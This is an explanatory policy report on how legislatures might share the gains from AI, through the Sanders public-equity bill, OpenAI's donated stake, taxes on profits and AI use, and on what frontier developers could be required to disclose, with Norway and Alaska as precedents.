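# Democratic decisions on sharing the gains from AI and on what AI developers must disclose

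## What has to be decided, and why by voters and legislatures?

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the general-purpose models that write software, answer questions and do a growing share of office work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are the best known in the United States. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and usually define them by the computing power used to train their models and, for the heaviest duties, by revenue. Their growth has put two questions before legislatures. The first is about benefit distribution, the rules that determine who receives the income and wealth that advanced AI creates. The second is about transparency obligations, the legal duties to disclose information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or users.

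To share the gains from AI, a legislature has to decide how much the public receives and in what form. The public could take its share as tax revenue, company stock, or a claim on future profits, and could then spend it on services or pay it out in cash. The amounts under discussion differ tenfold. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would move half the stock of certain AI companies into a public fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed handing over 5% of OpenAI and suggested that rivals do the same, according to the British magazine Prospect. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. At that value, the difference between 5% and 50% of Anthropic is nearly $790 billion.

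A disclosure rule must specify what developers disclose and to whom. The facts could include profits and the tax paid on them, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, accidents, and evidence of which jobs customers have automated. Some facts do harm if they become public. For example, a regulator can use a report of an unrepaired security hole, but a newspaper should not print it. California and some other states already impose such duties on frontier developers.

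### Who decides now

When a legislature does nothing, others make these choices, starting with company boards. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes how the company is governed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these buyers generally cannot affect any outcome, however they vote. The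 directors must consider people whom Anthropic affects but who own no stock, but those people cannot vote.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of stock would preserve this control even if the foundation sold its entire 26% stake. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. This ratio is a poor measure of generosity because stock in an unlisted company is hard to sell, but the foundation chose the sum without any say from voters.

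Investors decide how fast the industry grows. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives a projection of more than $1 trillion in worldwide AI-related investment for 2026. Executive agencies can also make their own deals. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy have negotiated equity, loans and revenue sharing with private firms, mostly in minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing. President Trump also reportedly discussed government stakes with AI companies, but nobody had published details as of July 2026.

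Tax law already gives the public a share. The federal rate on corporate profits is 21%, but deductions and credits bring actual payments far below that. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which wants Congress to close corporate tax breaks, calculates in its *Corporate Tax Avoidance* tracker that Alphabet paid 7.9% of its 2025 US profits in federal income tax, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%, for a total of about $18 billion on $414 billion of profit. Some of the largest deductions are for equipment and research, and these partly postpone tax instead of cancelling it, so figures from one year of heavy data-centre building overstate the permanent loss. Congress voted for those deductions, but it wrote them for business in general and never considered what the public should receive from AI.

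Few people hold the wealth from AI. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, cites an estimate that Anthropic's founders and employees have as much wealth as the bottom third of Americans combined. Savers with pensions and index funds gain something too, since eight technology companies with large AI activities make up over 40% of the S&P 500. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reported that stocks reached a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025. But the poorer half of households holds only 1.1% of stocks and mutual fund shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

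### The case for a democratic decision, and the objections

One argument for deciding these questions democratically is that people who own no AI stock would still suffer in an AI downturn, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) notes. The Congressional Research Service describes how damage from job losses could spread: displaced workers spend less, firms that sell to them lose revenue, and missed mortgage payments weaken banks. It found no evidence of widespread AI-related disruption in the labour market as of July 2026, so the argument about job losses rests on a forecast. The financial risk has more precedent, since the canal, railway and dot-com booms all ended in crashes that hurt people who had never invested. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that AI systems already influence who gets a loan or a university place,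 and concludes that citizens should be able to deliberate on what such systems are for.

One objection to this is that most voters and legislators lack the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A patient bears the risk of an operation but still does not tell the surgeon where to cut. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, answers that AI policy is complex, ambiguous and contested, and that structured argument among many parties suits such problems better than purely technical analysis. This seems right for some decisions and wrong for others. Specialists should measure a danger, but their training cannot tell them how much danger a society should accept in return for cheaper medicine, or who should bear the losses if the gamble fails. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) takes no position on exactly which decisions belong to the public, but it suggests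 whether and how AI agents may replace human workers as a plausible candidate. The public also seems to be the right body to set the principles for who gets the money and who gets the information, while drafting the tests and accounting rules seems better left to specialists.

Another argument is that the public contributed to AI. Developers trained their models on vast amounts of writing, images and code that other people made. According to Prospect, Sanders argues for public shares on the grounds that AI rests on this collective cultural production. Taxpayers also contributed. Canadians, for example, helped fund research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, when few companies were interested.

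Defenders of property rights reply that contributing to something does not by itself confer ownership. A novelist who learned to write in a public library owes the library no share of the royalties, and the investors who paid for chips and salaries did so under laws that entitled them to the returns. The reply has force, but it is more an objection to certain forms of public share than to the public's right to decide on one. The novelist still pays income tax. The US Constitution requires just compensation when government takes private property, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge a compulsory transfer of stock in court. A tax on profits would meet much less resistance on this ground. The argument from contribution also doesn't establish how large a share is fair, so someone still has to decide its size.

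A tax, a forced transfer of stock and a duty to disclose are all commands that the state backs with penalties. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace to Locke and Rousseau the idea that citizens hold political rights because government can coerce them. On this view, a company may give away its own stock on whatever terms it likes, but only lawmakers who answer to the governed may compel it to do so or to disclose information. This argument from consent does not depend on forecasts or on who wrote the training data.

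Critics of this argument say that legislatures are slow and majorities short-sighted. Fourie largely accepts the point about speed, because AI systems change so fast that a lasting regulatory regime is nearly impossible to build. Legislatures can deal with part of this problem by setting the goals themselves and delegating fast-moving details to a regulator, though the regulator then needs oversight. A short-sighted majority might also spend a fund that should last for generations, or go easy on companies whose dividends it receives. Prospect cites Norway as a warning, since the country owns a vast fund built on oil revenue and still issues licences to drill in the Arctic. But Norway had an oil industry to protect before it had a fund, so the licences are weak evidence of the fund's influence. Its elected governments have also saved more than $390,000 per citizen that they could have spent,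 which is good evidence against the charge of short sight. Company boards are not obviously more patient than legislatures. Huamani describes shareholder pressure on Anthropic to produce profits from a technology that the company's own leaders call an existential threat.

### How the two decisions depend on each other

The public cannot judge what share of the gains from AI to ask for without seeing profits, capabilities and effects on jobs. Profits are the clearest example. Prospect describes a circular arrangement in which the chip maker Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Outsiders find it hard to tell such spending from real demand, and a government that took shares because of it might end up sharing in a loss. Tax records are of limited help. Matthew Gardner of ITEP welcomed new Australian data on where American companies book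 their income because US disclosures often don't show this.

The effect on jobs matters even more to the calculation. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. If AI displaced 5% of that pay, replacing it would cost about $600 billion every year, while a 5% stake in Anthropic, at its first-day value, would provide about $88 billion once. So a stake that looks generous if few people lose work would replace little of the lost pay if many do. Developers know better than anyone how customers use their models and what the next models can do.

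Donations raise the same difficulty. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund inside the company. ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had decided how its plans would work, how transparent they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic was seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Anthropic promised more details in the coming months.

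How the gains are shared could also affect what the public learns about AI companies. If the government owned hundreds of billions of dollars in AI stock, officials would have a reason to keep bad news about those companies quiet, and Prospect suggests that Altman may regard 5% as a cheap price for lenient regulation. But Sanders's bill would give the government seats on company boards, and its representatives could learn things there that no disclosure law requires companies to reveal. Whether the public heard them would depend on the rules for those representatives.

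### Voting and deliberation

A democracy can decide by counting preferences through voting, or it can first try to improve those preferences through deliberation. In deliberation, people who face a common decision exchange reasons and evidence, which may change what they want. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) lists voting, deliberating and merely expressing an opinion among the possible meanings of taking part in a democratic decision. He also asks what rule should determine how votes add up.

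The voting rule can affect the outcome more than it seems to. Suppose the options are to take shares in AI companies, tax their profits, or change nothing. A third of voters rank them in that order. Another third want a tax, would settle for no change, and like shares least because they distrust state ownership. The remaining third want no change but prefer shares to a tax, since shares leave the companies' cash untouched. Two-thirds then prefer shares to a tax, two-thirds prefer a tax to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to shares. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Evidence could change this. If the voters who favoured a tax learned that the companies had no profits to tax, they might switch to shares or to no change, and either switch would produce a stable winner.

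*Democratising AI* (2023) says that decisions about AI profits, among others, should reflect the will of the people they affect. It treats legitimacy as the aim of deliberation, which need not end in agreement. A decision is legitimate in this sense when even people who dislike the outcome accept that the process was fair and well considered. Referendums, public hearings and citizens' assemblies can all serve that aim. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations.

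### Who counts as the public

Several of these arguments rest on the all-affected principle, which is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, calls it a very basic intuition about what democracy is good for. But the principle is hard to apply when deciding who may vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it its modern form, saw that it could require a different electorate for every decision, and perhaps more votes for people with more at stake. He also took half seriously a Latin American friend's remark that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections. Goodin accepted the conclusion that Dahl found troubling, namely that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them.

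*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, and that this reading defeats the principle's purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democratic unit. It also notes that if people are entitled to a say because of their interests, it is not obvious why each person should have an equal say. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine several ways to weight votes, including one that gives each person the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose.

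Under the rival all-subjected principle, the people a government can coerce are the ones who get a say, which gives a much simpler answer. Congress makes US law, so people under US law choose Congress. But that answer fits poorly with the argument from contribution, because the models learned from writing from around the world, and with the argument from risk. A translator in Manila who loses work to a model trained in San Francisco is outside the US electorate on any ordinary view. Fung and Gray note that influence can take forms weaker than a vote, such as standing to speak, or a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect outsiders. They also suggest using the all-affected principle more modestly, as a "democratic tripwire" that signals a need to look harder when a decision damages people who have no means of redress. Including the translator is easier for disclosure than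 for sharing the gains. She can read whatever a developer publishes without taking anything from anyone else, but any money a public fund sends to Manila leaves less for American voters.

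## How would public ownership of AI companies work?

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. The most detailed American plan for one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would pay only people in the United States. Senator Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would require companies to hand over shares, not cash, in a compulsory equity transfer. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. But the bill specifies practical details that looser proposals leave open, and some of them differ from Sanders's description.

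### The Sanders bill

The U.S. Senate's text of the Act covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count: running AI data centres, making chips and other hardware for them, building robots that work with some independence from people, and developing or selling AI models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improve. The tax would therefore reach far beyond frontier developers, to chip makers and data-centre landlords that have never trained a model.

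Many of these companies also have other businesses, and the bill gives them 90 days to split off their AI business. AT&T, by comparison, had about two years to break up in the 1980s. The new AI company could not share directors with the old one, and no company in another line of work could own part of it. The split would make the fund hard to value in advance. For example, the public would own half of Google's AI business, which no market has priced separately.

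Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of its equity. A company with 100 shares would create another 100. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 1% stake would become 0.5%. The company would have to issue every class of stock in proportion, so founders could not keep control through special voting shares like those at Anthropic. A company that underpaid would owe the tax as if the rate were 60%. One that moved abroad would generally still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept most of the stock or its managers stayed in the United States.

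An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. The sponsor's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls these lists bipartisan, but the bill gives senior members of the minority party only a right to be consulted, on five of the seats. A rule that no party may hold more than four seats gives the minority party stronger protection. Members would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own AI stock while in office or work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

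The commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allow. Half the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one without another shareholder's help. The representatives must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list does not include profit, and the bill shields representatives from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests. Sanders wants this power for its own sake, arguing in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American people must be able to slow AI down.

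A quarterly record would show the public how the commission voted, but the public would learn less about what happens in the boardroom. The bill requires an annual report on the positions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the report, read literally, would cover nobody. This looks like a drafting error that an amendment could fix. Even with that fix, the report would leave out important information that the company had not already published.

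The bill and its publicity differ most on payouts. According to the summary, the fund will distribute 5% of its value each year. The legal text only authorises Congress to appropriate that amount, so Congress would have to pass a spending law before anyone received money, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. The text also says that no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Unless the commission chose to sell some anyway, the cash would have to come from company dividends, and a company that spends everything it earns on chips and data centres may pay none.

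### Donated shares

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Every citizen would have a stake in the fund, which could invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the fund's first assets would come from.

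The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, later reported that OpenAI would donate 1% to 5% of its stock. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) calculated that value from OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in a March funding round. A company that donates equity negotiates the terms, and here nobody has yet settled who would run the fund, what votes the shares would carry, or how a government shareholder would fit with the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company. OpenAI hopes its rivals will give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

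The government may need new legislation to take a stake in an AI company, even if the shares are a gift. It acquired its 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law on semiconductor subsidies, but a deal with AI developers would likely require a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). President Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in an executive order in February 2025, but an order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

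According to Gardels, Altman once proposed a tougher plan, under which companies above a certain valuation would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares. A one-off gift of 5% equals about two years of that tax.

### What each plan would pay

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. At the same rate, a $42.6 billion stake in OpenAI would produce $2.1 billion, or about $6 each.

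Both results assume that the fund can raise cash equal to 5% of its value every year. If it could pass on only its dividends, the payments would be much smaller. In 2025, Norway's government fund, which owns shares in companies around the world, received dividends equal to about 1.8% of the value of its shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). The last column of the table uses that rate as a rough guide to normal dividends.

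| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per person at 5% | Yearly payment per person at 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $370 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $103 | $37 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | $2 |
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $1.25 | $0.45 |

The payment under Sanders's proposal would be about 160 times as large as the payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI. Taking 50% instead of 5% accounts for a factor of ten, and including the rest of the industry accounts for the remaining factor of 16. The number of companies taking part therefore affects the size of the payment even more than the share each one gives.

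The valuations are uncertain too. If a fund that owns half of each company is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion together. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $2.6 trillion of this, even at Anthropic's first-day market price in November, so most of the fund would have to be shares in chip makers, data-centre operators and the AI arms of the big technology companies. The estimate also uses share prices from before the bill existed, and investors would probably pay less for companies in which the government held half the votes. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, in which a limited group of investors agreed a price for a small part of the company. Nobody knows whether a government could sell a large stake at that price.

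### Norway and Alaska

Sanders's office cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Norway's fund held 22,014 billion kroner, or more than $2 trillion, on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The government deposits the oil and gas revenue it doesn't use in its budget, and withdraws the difference when it uses more than that revenue. Citizens receive public services rather than cheques. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they have estimated at 3% a year since 2017. The actual return after inflation and costs has averaged 4.5% a year since 1998. Without new oil money, the fund would slowly have lost purchasing power if Norway had paid out 5% a year, as Sanders proposes.

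Alaska also saves oil revenue in a fund, but since 1982 it has paid part of the returns directly to residents as a dividend. A formula based on the fund's performance used to set the amount, but lawmakers came to see it as unaffordable and abandoned it within the last decade (Fortune, 2025). The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to appropriate the dividend like any other spending, whatever the formula provides, so it now competes with schools and roads for funding. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee* described the 2025 amount as the lowest, after inflation, since the payments began.

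Alaska's legislators now bargain over the size of the Permanent Fund dividend. In early April 2026, a House committee proposed about $3,800 per person, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The full House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend, KTOO reported in *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The committee that reconciled the House and Senate budgets then chose $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, Sabbatini wrote in the Juneau Independent.

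In 2024 the dividend took 25% of the legislature's yearly draw on the fund, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024), and the rest was available for the state budget. Alaska's experience is therefore good evidence that a public fund can last for 50 years, but not that it can guarantee people an income. Sanders's payments would be just as vulnerable to cuts, because Congress would have to appropriate them and already spends far more than it collects.

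Norway and Alaska started their funds by saving income from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, as DeHaven notes, so they did not have to take shares from anyone. Other governments have put up money for stakes in AI. Fortune (2026) lists Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the countries planning or starting AI funds. The Congressional Research Service describes a £500 million British fund that backs domestic start-ups. It also describes more than a decade of Chinese state investment in AI companies, which often gives the government a say in their decisions. Sanders's bill instead bases its claim on the public's contribution to AI and declares the technology a public resource. A court would still have to decide whether Congress may take company stock on that basis.

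### Would the courts allow it?

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment required the government to compensate raisin growers for a programme that made them hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one season. AI shareholders could argue that they are likewise owed compensation for half of a company. But the raisin programme was not a tax, and the Court had repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings. This is probably why the bill sits in the tax code and calls the transfer an "excise tax". Requiring new shares may also help, since the company gives up nothing it already owned, though this clearly leaves its shareholders worse off.

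If the transfer counts as a tax, the Constitution may require Congress to divide it among the states by population. This rule applies to any "direct" tax except, under the Sixteenth Amendment, a tax on income. Dividing the Sanders tax this way would be absurd, because Mississippi would owe as much per resident as California. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, is exempt from the rule. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Court ruled that a tax on doing business as a corporation was an excise. But that tax took 1% of a company's income, while Sanders's would take half of its ownership, so challengers would argue that his is really a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court expressly left open whether Congress may tax people's holdings or net worth without dividing the tax among the states.

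The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax that companies can pay only in new stock, so nobody can be sure how it would rule. Letting companies choose to pay in cash would weaken the comparison with the raisin growers but do little to solve the direct-tax problem, while a voluntary donation avoids both problems.

### Effects on investment

Opponents of the bill expect it to drive away capital and talent. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that government directors would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that China would take the lead in AI. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expect companies to move offshore.

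The usual defence of a one-time levy on wealth fits this bill badly. That defence is that people cannot change their behaviour in response to the levy, since they have already done the work and bought the chips. But the bill would also take half of any company that later passes $200 million in AI sales, so people who invest in a start-up would have to expect to lose half of their stake if it succeeds. And whenever a covered company issued new shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

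Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. The company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. The fund gets a free share for every new share sold, so new investors pay less per share and the existing private owners bear the loss. Their holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, while the fund's rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. Borrowing the money would avoid this loss, so the bill would push AI companies, which have very large spending commitments, towards debt.

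Less investment in AI could have some benefits. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI-related investment in the United States will reach nearly $600 billion in 2026, and notes that spending on this scale could divert capital from other sectors. Some supporters of the bill would also welcome slower progress for its own sake. But the sponsor's $7 trillion estimate assumes that investors carry on as before, so supporters who want the bill to slow the industry cannot also count on that figure. OpenAI's proposal would have a much smaller effect on investment, because its shareholders would lose at most a twentieth of their holding, and only once.

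### A fund that owns one industry

AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). A loss of that size across Sanders's whole fund would reduce it to $5.25 trillion and cut the yearly payment from $1,030 to about $770. Payments would fall quickly because the bill ties them to the fund's average value over a single year. Alaska uses a five-year average to soften such swings.

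Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. This is true in that the public would not have paid for the shares, and the bill bars the commission from spending the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But half of any loss would still fall on the public's shares, and families or schools that had come to rely on the payments would have to make up any shortfall.

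The standard protection against such losses is to own many kinds of assets, but this has limits when so much of the world's stock market depends on AI. In a letter to Norway's finance ministry, Norges Bank (2026), the central bank that manages the Norwegian fund, described two stress tests in which AI falls short of investors' expectations. The fund lost 18% in one and 35% in the other, although technology companies make up only about a third of its shares and more than a quarter of its money is in bonds and other assets. A fund that owned only AI companies would presumably lose more. A slump could also be long. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* quotes Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, on the danger of a "lost decade", which would sharply reduce the money available to Norway's budget.

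There is still a reasonable case for concentrating the fund in AI companies. If AI replaces a large number of workers, AI companies should be very profitable, and the fund would pay the most when people most needed it. If AI disappoints, fewer people lose their jobs to it and smaller payments matter less. On this view the fund is a kind of insurance, and adding other assets would weaken it. But this only works if the profits go to the companies in the fund. Competition could make AI so cheap that most of the gains go to the banks, hospitals and retailers that use it. OpenAI's version could also own such firms, so it would be better insurance in that case, although a donation of $42.6 billion would give each person little cover.

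### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns AI stock also decides what AI companies may do. When news of OpenAI's offer broke in July 2026, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision, since holding back a model for safety reasons could lower the value of the public's shares. DeHaven adds that the federal government buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can prosecute them.

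The temptation grows with the size of the stake. The $2.1 billion a year from 5% of OpenAI would be about 0.03% of federal spending, which is too little to sway many officials. Sanders's $350 billion would be about 5%, and voters would notice if their cheques shrank. A stake in a single company also gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals. David Sherman of the cloud company io.net told Axios that OpenAI would gain a government stamp of approval. Equal stakes in all the companies would remove this bias, though the government would still have a reason to favour the industry as a whole.

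Sanders's bill tries to deal with the conflict by keeping profit out of the commission's goals and requiring it to publish its votes. These rules might work for the commission, but they would not bind Congress, which writes the laws on AI and would count on the fund for money to spend. The bill's two purposes also conflict. If the commission's directors block a profitable but dangerous product, the share price may fall, and the payments will fall with it.

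Norway avoids most of this problem because its fund invests entirely abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. The United States cannot do the same because the companies it wants a share of are mostly American. It could hold non-voting shares through a manager who has no contact with regulators. Officials would then have no boardroom role to protect, but they would still know that a strict rule could reduce the fund's value. Sanders also wants the public to be able to block a company's decisions, which non-voting shares would not allow.

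## How else could the gains be shared, at home and abroad?

A government can share in AI profits by taxing them, without owning stock or sitting on a board. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes existing taxes on profits as an implicit ownership stake. The government can also give people something other than a dividend, such as regular cash payments, a personal investment account or the use of AI.

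| Option | What the law taxes or gives | Who pays | Who receives | What officials must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on profits and capital gains | Company profits, gains on shares | Companies and investors in all industries | Whoever the legislature chooses | Profits, where companies earn them, asset prices |
| Tax on AI use | Tokens, computing or AI revenue | AI companies and, through prices, their customers | People in public job schemes, under one House bill | AI use and revenue, unemployment |
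| Basic income | Regular cash | Taxpayers | Everyone eligible | Identity and residence |
| Capital accounts | Shares in a personal account | Taxpayers, or AI companies that give stock | Account holders | Eligibility, perhaps which jobs AI threatens |
| Computing access | Free or cheap use of AI | Taxpayers or AI companies | Individuals, schools, small firms | Use, and what it is worth |

### Taxing profits and capital gains

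*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) attributes about three quarters of federal tax revenue to labour. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the Treasury will collect less on each dollar that shifts. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 21% on corporate profits (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030, though a shift towards profits could reduce that gain.

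Dynan and colleagues estimate how much the shift matters. In the harshest of their four scenarios, AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year for 30 years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They put the tax rate on that income at 15%. Income from new equipment and buildings that earn only an ordinary return is taxed at about 10%. Exceptional profits and returns on older assets are taxed at 21% at the company, and shareholders' gains are then taxed at an effective 9%. That leaves 72 cents of each dollar (0.79 × 0.91), a combined rate of 28%. They average the 10% and 28% rates to get 19%, then lower that to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

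At that rate, federal debt after 30 years would be below current projections by 49% of GDP. If some of the gains went to highly paid workers instead, and the Treasury collected 25.9%, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. At the 25.9% rate, half as much extra growth would reduce debt by the same 49% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues offer these scenarios as illustrations and do not say how likely each is, but the comparison is a strong argument for deciding how to tax capital before the gains arrive.

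Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) calls for higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a stronger minimum tax on very large companies, a wealth tax, and a tax on the energy that AI data centres use. She would spend the money on health care, education, guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits. She names no rates, so it is unclear how much of this the taxes would cover. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI's April policy paper also suggested higher taxes on corporate income and top earners' capital gains, along with tax credits for firms that keep and retrain workers.

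Raising the capital gains rate would do little about investors who never sell. As ITEP explains, the tax code does not treat a gain as income until the owner sells the asset. A founder whose shares rise from $1 million to $10 billion can borrow against them for living expenses and owe nothing on the gain. If the founder dies still holding the shares, the heirs can treat the value on that day as their purchase price, so nobody ever pays income tax on the increase. Ending this rule, known as stepped-up basis, would not require a new tax. A wealth tax would collect money sooner, but officials would have to value unlisted companies every year, and the tax might not survive a constitutional challenge.

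ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological innovation, objects that heavier taxes on capital could slow AI adoption and research (ITIF 2026). Korinek and Lockwood would limit the damage by taxing economic rents, which are returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. Letting companies deduct the cost of equipment helps to target the tax at rents. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips, deducts the full cost at once, and gets back $120. At a 21% tax rate, the deduction saves it $21, so it risks $79 of its own money and ends up with $94.80 after tax. At 35%, it risks $65 and ends up with $78. Either way it earns 20% on its own money, so the higher rate doesn't make the investment less attractive.

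This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the cost from and cannot shift its earnings abroad. It also conflicts with Warren's plan. She sees tax breaks for equipment as a reward for replacing people, since employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on machines. Removing the breaks would protect some jobs, but it would discourage investments that make workers more productive.

### Taxing the use of AI

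AI companies may have no taxable profit for years, even if their customers are already cutting jobs. A tax on AI use would bring in money from the first sale. Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill to create such a tax, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, in August 2026. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data by which AI companies measure usage. When unemployment is 5% or less, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The token charge is larger only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, so most companies would probably pay on revenue, and the token charge would apply to those that give AI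 away or sell it very cheaply.

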